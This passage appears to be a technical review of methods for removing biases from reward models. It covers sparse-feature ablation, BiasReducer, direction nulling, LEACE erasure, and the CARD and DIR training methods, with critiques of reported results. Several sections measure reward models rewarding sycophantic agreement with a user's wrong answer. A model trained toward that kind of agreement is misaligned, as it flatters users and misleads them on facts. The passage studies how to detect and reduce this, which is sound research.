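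The training data may explain why the reward model gives lower scores to responses with web addresses. A commenter found 940 examples in Anthropic's training data where only the rejected response contained a web address, and 199 where only the preferred response did. Another commenter asked whether reading high-scoring responses would reveal the same biases. Riggs replied that features also help isolate a cause, since a rewritten response may change several things at once. He didn't compare the two approaches.

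### SteerRM: switching off formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used sparse features to reduce a bias towards Markdown in six reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B. They used existing autoencoders trained on the base language model, with 131,072 features per layer, and proceeded as follows:

1. Have GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, then remove the markup without changing the words.
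2. Average each feature's activation over the tokens of each version, leaving out special tokens such as those that mark the end of a text.
3. Score each feature highly if Markdown raises its activation by a large and consistent amount.
4. Set the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

These pairs are unusually clean because removing the markup neither adds nor deletes claims. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after the edit.

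| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| AllenAI, from the instruction-tuned model | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

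Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1, as expected if the models rely less on formatting. Normal accuracy, measured by comparing answers in the same style, fell in every model, but only by 1.0 point on average, so the edit seems to have removed mostly style.

Besides switching off ten features, Sun and colleagues replace the hidden state with its reconstruction, which discards whatever the dictionary fails to capture. In layers 0 to 9, reconstruction alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14. The table compares the edited models with the originals, so it doesn't separate the effect of switching off the features from the effect of reconstruction. Reconstructing the same layers without zeroing any features would separate them.

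Results with fewer pairs suggest that the choice of features does matter. When the researchers used 100 pairs instead of 500 to select ten features for the Skywork model, six of the features were the same, but Hard accuracy rose by 1.4 points rather than 9.2. They describe performance with 100 pairs as comparable to the default, which is roughly true of overall accuracy but not of Hard accuracy.

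Most of the top formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, and Sun and colleagues conclude that formatting bias is encoded in shallow layers. But they searched only layers 0 to 9, because reconstruction became much worse after that. The early features also mostly detect symbols, such as the double asterisks that make text bold, and the network may turn those symbols into a preference in later layers.

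The features' labels can be misleading too. GPT-4o-mini labelled them from the text that activated them most. It described one feature as references to data structures and functions in programming, but the examples show it responding to Markdown emphasis. Another feature responds to double asterisks almost anywhere. In Python, double asterisks mean "to the power of", so switching this feature off might also hide a difference in content between two programs.

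A feature that detects Markdown can also affect the reward differently in different models. Sun and colleagues applied the features they found in Skywork's model to the other models. In Tulu 3, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. The drop in Normal accuracy shows that the edit removed information that Tulu 3 used to compare answers with the same formatting.

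A smaller experiment applied the method to politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers reduced the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The test set had 200 pairs, so the recovery amounts to ten.

### Are sparse features better than one simple direction?

Sun and colleagues compared their method with a simpler edit that subtracts the average difference between hidden states for Markdown and plain text at each layer. The simpler edit reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires a sparse decomposition.

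The simpler edit, which subtracts the same vector from every response, is a poor test of a single direction because it also changes plain responses that never contained the vector. Nulling removes only as much of the direction as each response contains. Subtracting the vector at several layers makes the problem worse. If Markdown adds v to the residual stream in layer 1 and later layers carry it along unchanged, subtracting v at three layers removes 3v from a response that contained it once.

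The Skywork results look like this kind of overcorrection. Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% while Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, so the model had apparently switched to a strong preference for plain text. A fairer comparison would null the direction at one layer or set the component along it to the average for plain responses.

Other evidence counts against the conclusion. When Fein and colleagues nulled a length direction at the last layer, mean accuracy on RewardBench2 fell by only 0.8 points. They cite AxBench in support of difference-of-means directions, which detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did on that benchmark. AxBench tested generative models, so this result may not hold for reward models. But when a developer already knows the bias and has good contrast pairs, a difference-of-means direction is the sensible place to start.

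### BiasReducer: coordinates with assigned meanings

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) assigns meanings to some features before training instead of interpreting them afterward. It covers seven attributes chosen in advance (length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy), so it does not search for unknown biases.

Their dictionary is also much smaller than usual. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has 256 coordinates, half of which remain active. They train it on the difference between the chosen and rejected hidden states in 53,678 preference pairs, with extra terms in the loss for the labelled coordinates:

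- **Text measurements.** The length coordinate, for example, has to track the difference in word count more closely than the other coordinates do, and the loss penalises correlations between each attribute and the other labelled coordinates.
- **Controlled rewrites.** Lengthening an answer has to move the length coordinate up, and shortening it has to move it down. Hedging has no rewrites.
- **Rewriting artefacts.** A separate coordinate absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, similar to the rewriting signature that RATE tries to cancel.

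Liu and colleagues then test the coordinates by removing each kind of supervision. The table gives averages over five reward models. Leakage measures how strongly a coordinate is associated with the wrong attributes, and sign accuracy is how often a rewrite moves the coordinate in the right direction. The last three columns show the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from combining up to four edits.

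| Training | Correlation with own attribute | Leakage | Sign accuracy | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.99 | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
| No text measurements | 0.17 | 0.31 | 1.00 | +7.1 | +13.7 | +2.8 |
| No rewrites | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.75 | +6.6 | +14.7 | +5.8 |
| No artefact coordinate | 0.55 | 0.09 | 1.00 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +6.1 |
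| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.26 | – | – | +5.0 | +7.4 | +1.1 |

The sign test is easy to pass, since even without text measurements the coordinates moved the right way on nearly every rewrite, though they hardly tracked the attributes in ordinary responses. Even in the full method, a correlation of 0.55 means a coordinate shares only about 30% of its variance with its attribute.

Accurate labels also explain little of the gain on RM-Bench Hard. Removing the text measurements cut the correlation from 0.55 to 0.17 but reduced the gain only from 8.3 to 7.1 points. On JudgeBiasBench, however, where the edits have to suit seven different biases, the same change cut the gain by more than half.

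### Why the edit doesn't use the dictionary direction

To edit the reward head, Liu and colleagues compute each attribute's covariance direction,

Cₐ = Cov(h, zₐ)

where zₐ is the attribute's coordinate for an individual response. This direction includes everything in the hidden state that tends to rise or fall with zₐ. They subtract a multiple of w's component along it, from an eighth of the component to twice its size. Subtracting exactly the whole component gives a reward that has zero covariance with zₐ on the data used to compute Cₐ.

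The dictionary direction only describes what zₐ adds to the reconstruction when the other coordinates stay fixed. Editing along it produced average gains of 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 for a single covariance edit. In four of the five models, editing along the dictionary direction changed accuracy by less than one point on every benchmark, perhaps because the dictionary directions were nearly orthogonal to w.

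The earlier example of length and correctness shows what the covariance edit does. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and w = (0, 1), so the head uses only correctness. The dictionary direction for length is (1, 0), and removing it changes nothing. The covariance direction is (1, 0.8), and removing it gives

w′ = (0, 1) − (0.8/1.64)(1, 0.8) = (−0.49, 0.61)

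Apart from its scale, this is the decorrelated head (−0.8, 1) from the earlier section, which penalises length even though the original head gave length no weight. A covariance edit can therefore introduce a length penalty where longer answers were in fact better.

Liu and colleagues limit this risk by choosing the largest edit that lowers accuracy on held-out preference data by at most two percentage points. For each new dataset, they select edits by how strongly the reward varies with each attribute and how much each edit changes the rewards. They use the test responses for this selection, but not people's preference labels.

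| Benchmark | Original | Better fine-tuning baseline | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the least convincing because a rule that always picked the shorter response would score 100% there. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark from human comparisons in which the losing response was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much Markdown. RM-Bench Hard also tends to favor shorter responses, and, as in the HARVE experiments, there are no Easy scores for comparison.

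JudgeBiasBench is more informative because its subsets also cover biases such as sentiment and appeals to authority. The average gain there was 6.9 points, though fine-tuning did better for two of the five models.

Liu and colleagues also trained assistants with an edited reward model, which provides stronger evidence than another fixed test would. When Qwen3-4B was trained with the original RM-Mistral-7B, its answers averaged 331 words, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged 74% of them unnecessarily verbose. Training with the edited version reduced the average to 285 words and the verbose share to 58%, while judged quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For a Llama assistant, the verbose share fell from 70% to 55% and quality was practically unchanged. The edit therefore reduced verbosity without noticeably lowering judged quality, at least on the 100 test prompts and with this reward model, which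 had gained the most from editing on two of the three benchmarks.

### Neurons that serve two objectives

Sparse features are meant to separate things that share neurons. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied how much helpfulness and harmlessness share neurons in a reward model. They didn't compare style with content, so their results are relevant to neuron sharing in general but don't show which neurons carry style.

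In one study, researchers trained 54 small reward models from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harmlessness comparisons and some on both. In each single-objective model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that objective's data. Zeroing these neurons in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing them in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

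The neurons selected for the two objectives overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number on both lists divided by the number on either. Random selections with the same share of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Tanwar and Atanasova then zeroed different groups in the models trained on both objectives:

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for both objectives | −10.0 | −4.4 |
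| Selected for harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Selected for helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. The selection method is a bigger concern, because a neuron that is highly active on almost any dialogue will appear on both lists, whatever it contributes to either objective. Setting such a neuron to zero is also a severe change, because zero is far from its usual value. Selecting neurons by their activation on neutral text would be a useful control.

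Patching gives more direct evidence of conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness model into a mixed model, then did the same from a harmlessness model, and scored how often both swaps changed accuracy in the same direction, from −1 (never) to 1 (always). The score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, so almost all the evidence that the two swaps have opposite effects comes from the harmlessness tasks.

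If some neurons carry both style and correctness, switching off a "verbosity neuron" could also make a reward model worse at recognising correct answers. Researchers could test this by training one reward model on pairs that differ only in length and another on pairs that differ only in correctness, then comparing and patching their neurons.

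## Biases that removing one direction does not fix

Fein and colleagues removed much of the length bias and most of the hedging penalty in the reward models they tested by nulling one direction. They think this method cannot fix two other biases, which are rewarding responses that agree with the user and rewarding the writing style of particular language models. They call these two biases high-complexity, and call length, hedging and answer position low-complexity.

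### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They add a sentence to the question in which the user suggests a right or wrong answer, then check which answer gets the highest reward. A wrong suggestion should make no difference on questions that a model answers correctly without one, but Skywork-Qwen-8B, the most resistant of the five models, still gave the suggested wrong answer the highest reward 23.7% of the time. The rate was 58.3% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 63.3% for DeBERTa.

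When the user suggested the right answer to such questions, the newer models chose it 84.0% to 99.6% of the time, but DeBERTa only 60.2%. DeBERTa had chosen all of those answers without the suggestion, so the extra sentence must disrupt its ranking for reasons unrelated to agreement. Adding a neutral sentence instead would show how much of the 63.3% comes from the same disruption.

The researchers then nulled an agreement direction, which they built from responses that repeat the user's suggestion and responses that give a different answer. The table shows percentages before and after nulling. Harmful agreement means following a wrong suggestion on a question the model otherwise gets right. Helpful agreement means choosing the right answer after a right suggestion on a question it otherwise gets wrong.

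| Reward model | Harmful, GSM8K-MC | Helpful, GSM8K-MC | Harmful, BigBench | Helpful, BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 → 78.5 | 61.1 → 24.6 | 68.7 → 64.6 | 41.2 → 34.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 → 88.7 | 96.3 → 27.6 | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 → 46.9 | 50.2 → 29.0 | 30.5 → 17.7 | 35.9 → 16.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 → 22.3 | 35.3 → 26.9 | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 |
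| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 → 42.2 | 69.1 → 24.7 | 54.5 → 30.2 | 65.9 → 26.2 |

The worst case is AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K-MC, the multiple-choice version of the maths problems, and it is the only one where harmful agreement rose significantly. Averaged across all five models and four question sets, harmful agreement fell from 44.0% to 38.4%, but helpful agreement fell more, from 51.1% to 27.0%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals.

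Part of this trade-off comes from how it is measured. A reward model that ignored the user completely would score 0% on both measures, because it would keep every answer, right or wrong. A successful edit should therefore cause some loss of helpful agreement.

That doesn't explain why harmful agreement fell so little. If nulling also removed information about correctness, helpful agreement would fall further and harmful agreement would rise, cancelling some of the improvement. The averages and the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B both fit this explanation. On GSM8K-MC, helpful agreement ended between 24.6% and 29.0% in every model, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

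The overlap could still come from the examples used to build the direction. If their suggested answers were usually right, the direction would also contain correctness, for the same reason the verbosity direction was contaminated in the earlier worked example. Using equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions would cancel that part. A cleaner measure of the damage would be how often the model agrees with right suggestions on questions it already gets right. An edit that removed only deference would leave that rate close to 100%.

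### The writing style of particular models

For model style, Fein and colleagues measure how likely each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families would be to write a given response. The score s_m is the log-probability that model m assigns to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes. Ordinary text gets a high score from every model, so they subtract the median score of the other nine:

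Δs_m = s_m − median(scores of the other models)

If one model scores a response at −0.50 and the median score from the other models is −0.60, then Δs_m is +0.10, and the response is more typical of that model than of the others. The researchers computed Δs_m for 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts and measured its Spearman rank correlation with the reward.

| Reward model | Average size over ten models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The reward model's own base | Most negative |
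|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | – | −0.23 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough share of the variance in reward ranks, so an average of 0.1 corresponds to 1% and the largest value, 0.37, to about 14%. Fein and colleagues found that the highest positive correlation for all five reward models was with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which none of the five was built from. This gives little support to their warning that a reward model might inflate the scores of an assistant that shares its base model.

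The researchers describe the correlations as contamination of the reward by style, but quality could also produce them. For the Skywork models, several of the negative correlations are with older or smaller language models, such as Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could happen if weaker models assign higher probability to weaker writing. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, so topic may contribute. The results held when the researchers changed the normalisation, the type of correlation and the set of comparison models, but none of these checks controls for quality or topic. Comparing equally correct responses to the same prompt would control for both.

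Fein and colleagues argue that a linear correction can't work for this bias because the style signal depends on the prompt and is mixed with content. They don't report removing a style direction and recomputing the rewards, so their claim is a prediction.

### Three reasons a direction can fail

Calling a bias complex doesn't identify what went wrong. There are at least three possible causes, and they leave different traces.

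| Why nulling fails | A new linear probe after one removal | What happens to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The feature overlaps with a useful signal | Near chance | The bias shrinks, and accuracy falls too |
| The feature is spread over several directions | Above chance until more directions are gone | Each removal shrinks the bias further, with little loss of accuracy |
| The network encodes the feature nonlinearly | Near chance even before the removal, although a nonlinear classifier succeeds | Effects that differ between groups of responses remain |

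A new classifier can succeed after one removal even when the feature moves every hidden state by the same vector, as the earlier two-coordinate example showed, so the probe column alone cannot show that a feature uses more than one direction. Building separate directions from different subjects would help test this. If removing the agreement direction built from maths questions leaves the bias on history questions unchanged, and removing both the maths and history directions fixes both subjects, the feature does use more than one direction.

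When the reward head is linear, nonlinear encoding can defeat nulling only in a limited way. Removing the difference-of-means direction equalises the two groups' average rewards, but it can miss an effect whose size or sign depends on something else. Suppose agreement adds 1 to the reward when the user is right and subtracts 1 when the user is wrong, which is the desired behaviour for sycophancy. If there are equal numbers of each case, the average effect is zero, so there is no direction to remove.

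Fein and colleagues describe high-complexity biases both as hard to decompose into linear directions and as collinear with useful signals. These descriptions don't match, because a perfectly linear feature can also be collinear with useful signals.

Their repeated-removal test, which they offer as independent evidence for the division, is also inconclusive. As noted in the section on probes, one removal worked about as well for model style as for length, and the sycophancy probe didn't compare agreement with disagreement. The division into low and high complexity therefore mostly restates which interventions worked, and for model style it isn't based on an intervention at all. They do call the taxonomy empirically descriptive, and it is still useful as a guide to which biases a developer should try to null first.

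### What linear erasure guarantees

Some of these failures may come from nulling as a method, and a more careful linear edit could avoid them. The standard one is least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023), which makes the covariance between the edited hidden state and the feature zero. For a feature with two values, both groups then have the same average hidden state. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls the resulting property linear guardedness: no linear classifier can predict the feature with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual convex losses. Among all edits of the form Ah + c that achieve this, LEACE changes the hidden states least.

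Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference between the group averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. For two groups, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

LEACE moves h along δ, as nulling does, but calculates how far using different weights, Σ⁻¹δ. In the terms used earlier, δ is the displacement and Σ⁻¹δ is the readout, while nulling uses δ for both. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a direction by steering is the special case of LEACE in which the hidden states have zero mean and identity covariance, conditions that real hidden states don't meet.

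Nulling and LEACE can give very different results. Suppose that in the earlier example, where h = (s + t, t) and s is 1 for hedged responses, t is the quality of the answer. With the head w = (1, 0), the reward is s + t. Nulling the difference-of-means direction (1, 0) gives every response a reward of 0, which removes quality along with hedging. LEACE recovers s from the difference between the two coordinates and, if half the responses are hedged, leaves a reward of t + 0.5. An experimenter who tried only nulling would wrongly conclude that hedging can't be separated from quality in this model. Fein and colleagues' sycophancy results may reflect the same limitation of nulling.

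LEACE has no such advantage if hedged answers in the data are also worse on average, because δ then includes quality. SPLINCE, a later method, also requires the covariance between the hidden state and a task label, such as correctness, to stay the same. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) expresses both requirements, removing the covariance with style and preserving the covariance with correctness, as constraints on one linear edit. They conflict when the two covariances point along the same line, because no edit can both delete and preserve that line. Researchers could check whether sycophancy is "collinear with useful signals" in this precise sense.

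If the feature's value is known for every response, as word count is, an even smaller edit is possible. Oracle LEACE regresses the feature out of h, like the length control for probes described earlier, but keeps the average of h unchanged. At the reward head, this amounts to

r′ = r − (Cov(r, ℓ) / Var(ℓ)) · (ℓ − average ℓ)

where ℓ is the length. This is an ordinary length correction that anyone could apply to the rewards without opening the model.

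Linear erasure leaves several gaps even when it works as designed:

- **Rankings.** *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that equal averages don't make every linear score useless for ranking. Suppose that after erasure three long answers have rewards of −1, −1 and 2, and all short answers have 0. Both groups average 0, but a short answer beats a long one two times in three.
- **Subgroups.** The guarantee covers the pooled data. In the invented two-by-two grid, erasure could make the average effect of verbosity zero and still leave −0.7 for the correct answer and +0.7 for the incorrect one.
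- **Nonlinear readers.** Suppose that on one coordinate, hedged responses are at −1 or +1 equally often and unhedged ones are at 0. The averages match, yet the absolute value identifies every hedge.

Later layers can rebuild a feature after its direction is removed, which matters most when the edit comes early in the network. An MLP can compute an absolute value from two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative ones, and write the result to the residual stream, where the reward head can use it. Attention can also bring in the feature from tokens that the experimenter didn't edit. Editing the vector that enters the reward head avoids both problems because no layers remain to rebuild the feature, but it can't separate features that earlier layers have already mixed.

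### Training a bias-free representation

A developer can instead train the network from the start to keep the bias separate. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that two kinds of hidden variables generate each text: spurious variables, which depend on a measurable attribute S such as length, and bias-free variables, which are independent of S. The paper proves that a model that matches the data can recover the bias-free variables, up to an invertible transformation, if changing S changes the distribution of the spurious variables enough.

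The proof excludes the hardest case, in which correct answers in the data are usually longer. Correctness then isn't independent of length, so it counts as spurious under the definition. A second theorem doesn't require a measured attribute, but it does require several labellers whose preferences have all the bias-free variables in common and no spurious ones. If every labeller likes long answers, length counts as bias-free.

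The CARD method first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the text from them. It splits those numbers into two parts, one of which is meant to be free of bias, and penalises any statistical dependence, linear or not, between that part and S. A small reward model then learns from the bias-free part alone. On synthetic data, the recovered variables matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83.

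To test sycophancy, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training responses, so that the phrase usually accompanied correct answers. They weakened or reversed this pattern in the tests. For a second bias, they trained on shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy over the different test mixtures.

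| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Earlier method with an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD clearly helps, although 0.63 is not far above chance. Ng and colleagues also trained reward models on each part of the representation for the shoe reviews. The lowest accuracy was 0.60 with the bias-free part, 0.53 with the spurious part and 0.55 with both. Most of the improvement over the ordinary model's 0.31 therefore came from switching to the autoencoder's representation, rather than from separating it into parts. A separate measure of reliance on colour and size, where 0 means no reliance, gives better evidence for the split. The bias-free part scored 0.15, compared with 0.42 for both parts together. But if the spurious part held only colour and size, its accuracy should have fallen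 well below chance once the pattern reversed. Its accuracy of 0.53 suggests that it also contains some sentiment.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a full-size reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method, DIR, penalises mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For length, each training step works as follows:

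1. Subtract the rejected response's last hidden state from the chosen one's.
2. Train a small two-layer classifier to tell from this difference whether the chosen response is longer.
3. Update the reward model to lower the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times a penalty, which is high when the classifier finds a pair's true label more probable than the labels of other pairs.

Because the classifier is nonlinear, the penalty can act on information that LEACE would leave behind. The penalty is also stricter than necessary, since length information orthogonal to w doesn't affect the reward.

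The length results are modest. The correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench, pooled across different prompts, fell from 0.533 to 0.468. On a chat benchmark, an assistant trained with the DIR reward model won 54.3% of comparisons against the starting model and averaged 679 tokens per answer, down from 754. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 47.9% to 64.4%, but Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% and Normal accuracy from 73.6% to 71.3%. Edits to finished models produced mostly the same trade-off.

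For formatting, Li and colleagues added a small number of training pairs in which the winning response differed from the other only in having bold text or a list. The ordinary model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, while DIR brought both to within two points of the ideal 50%. In these pairs, the training data therefore already separated style from content.

The sycophancy test adds "Yes, you are right." to a share of the training pairs, and then to the rejected responses in the test. A model unaffected by the phrase would be equally accurate with and without it. The table gives accuracy without the phrase, then with it, for four of the nine training mixtures.

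| Pairs with the phrase | How often it is on the chosen response | Ordinary | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 86.0, 88.9 | 87.4, 93.9 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4, 82.6 | 87.4, 88.6 |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3, 85.3 | 86.2, 90.3 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4, 79.7 | 87.2, 86.2 |

In the last row, DIR cuts the drop in accuracy from 6.7 points to 1.0. But in the three mixtures where the phrase appeared mostly on rejected responses, accuracy was higher with the phrase than without it, by 3.8 to 6.5 points for the DIR models and 2.9 to 8.4 points for the ordinary models. Both kinds of model therefore seem to penalise the phrase. Li and colleagues count higher accuracy as greater robustness, but if the two test sets are otherwise comparable, these gaps suggest that the reward still depends on the phrase.

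DIR also worked less well when it penalised two biases at once. With the phrase in 40% of pairs, accuracy on the test with the phrase was 88.6% when DIR targeted only sycophancy and 84.4% when it targeted length as well. The ordinary model scored 82.6%.

Neither set of experiments tests the kind of agreement that nulling failed to remove. A fixed opening phrase resembles the fixed hedge, which nulling handled fairly well. In Fein and colleagues' test, the response instead agrees by giving the same answer as the user. Researchers could test whether training can separate features that a linear edit can't by training CARD or DIR on pairs with this kind of agreement and nulling an agreement direction in an ordinary model trained on the same data.
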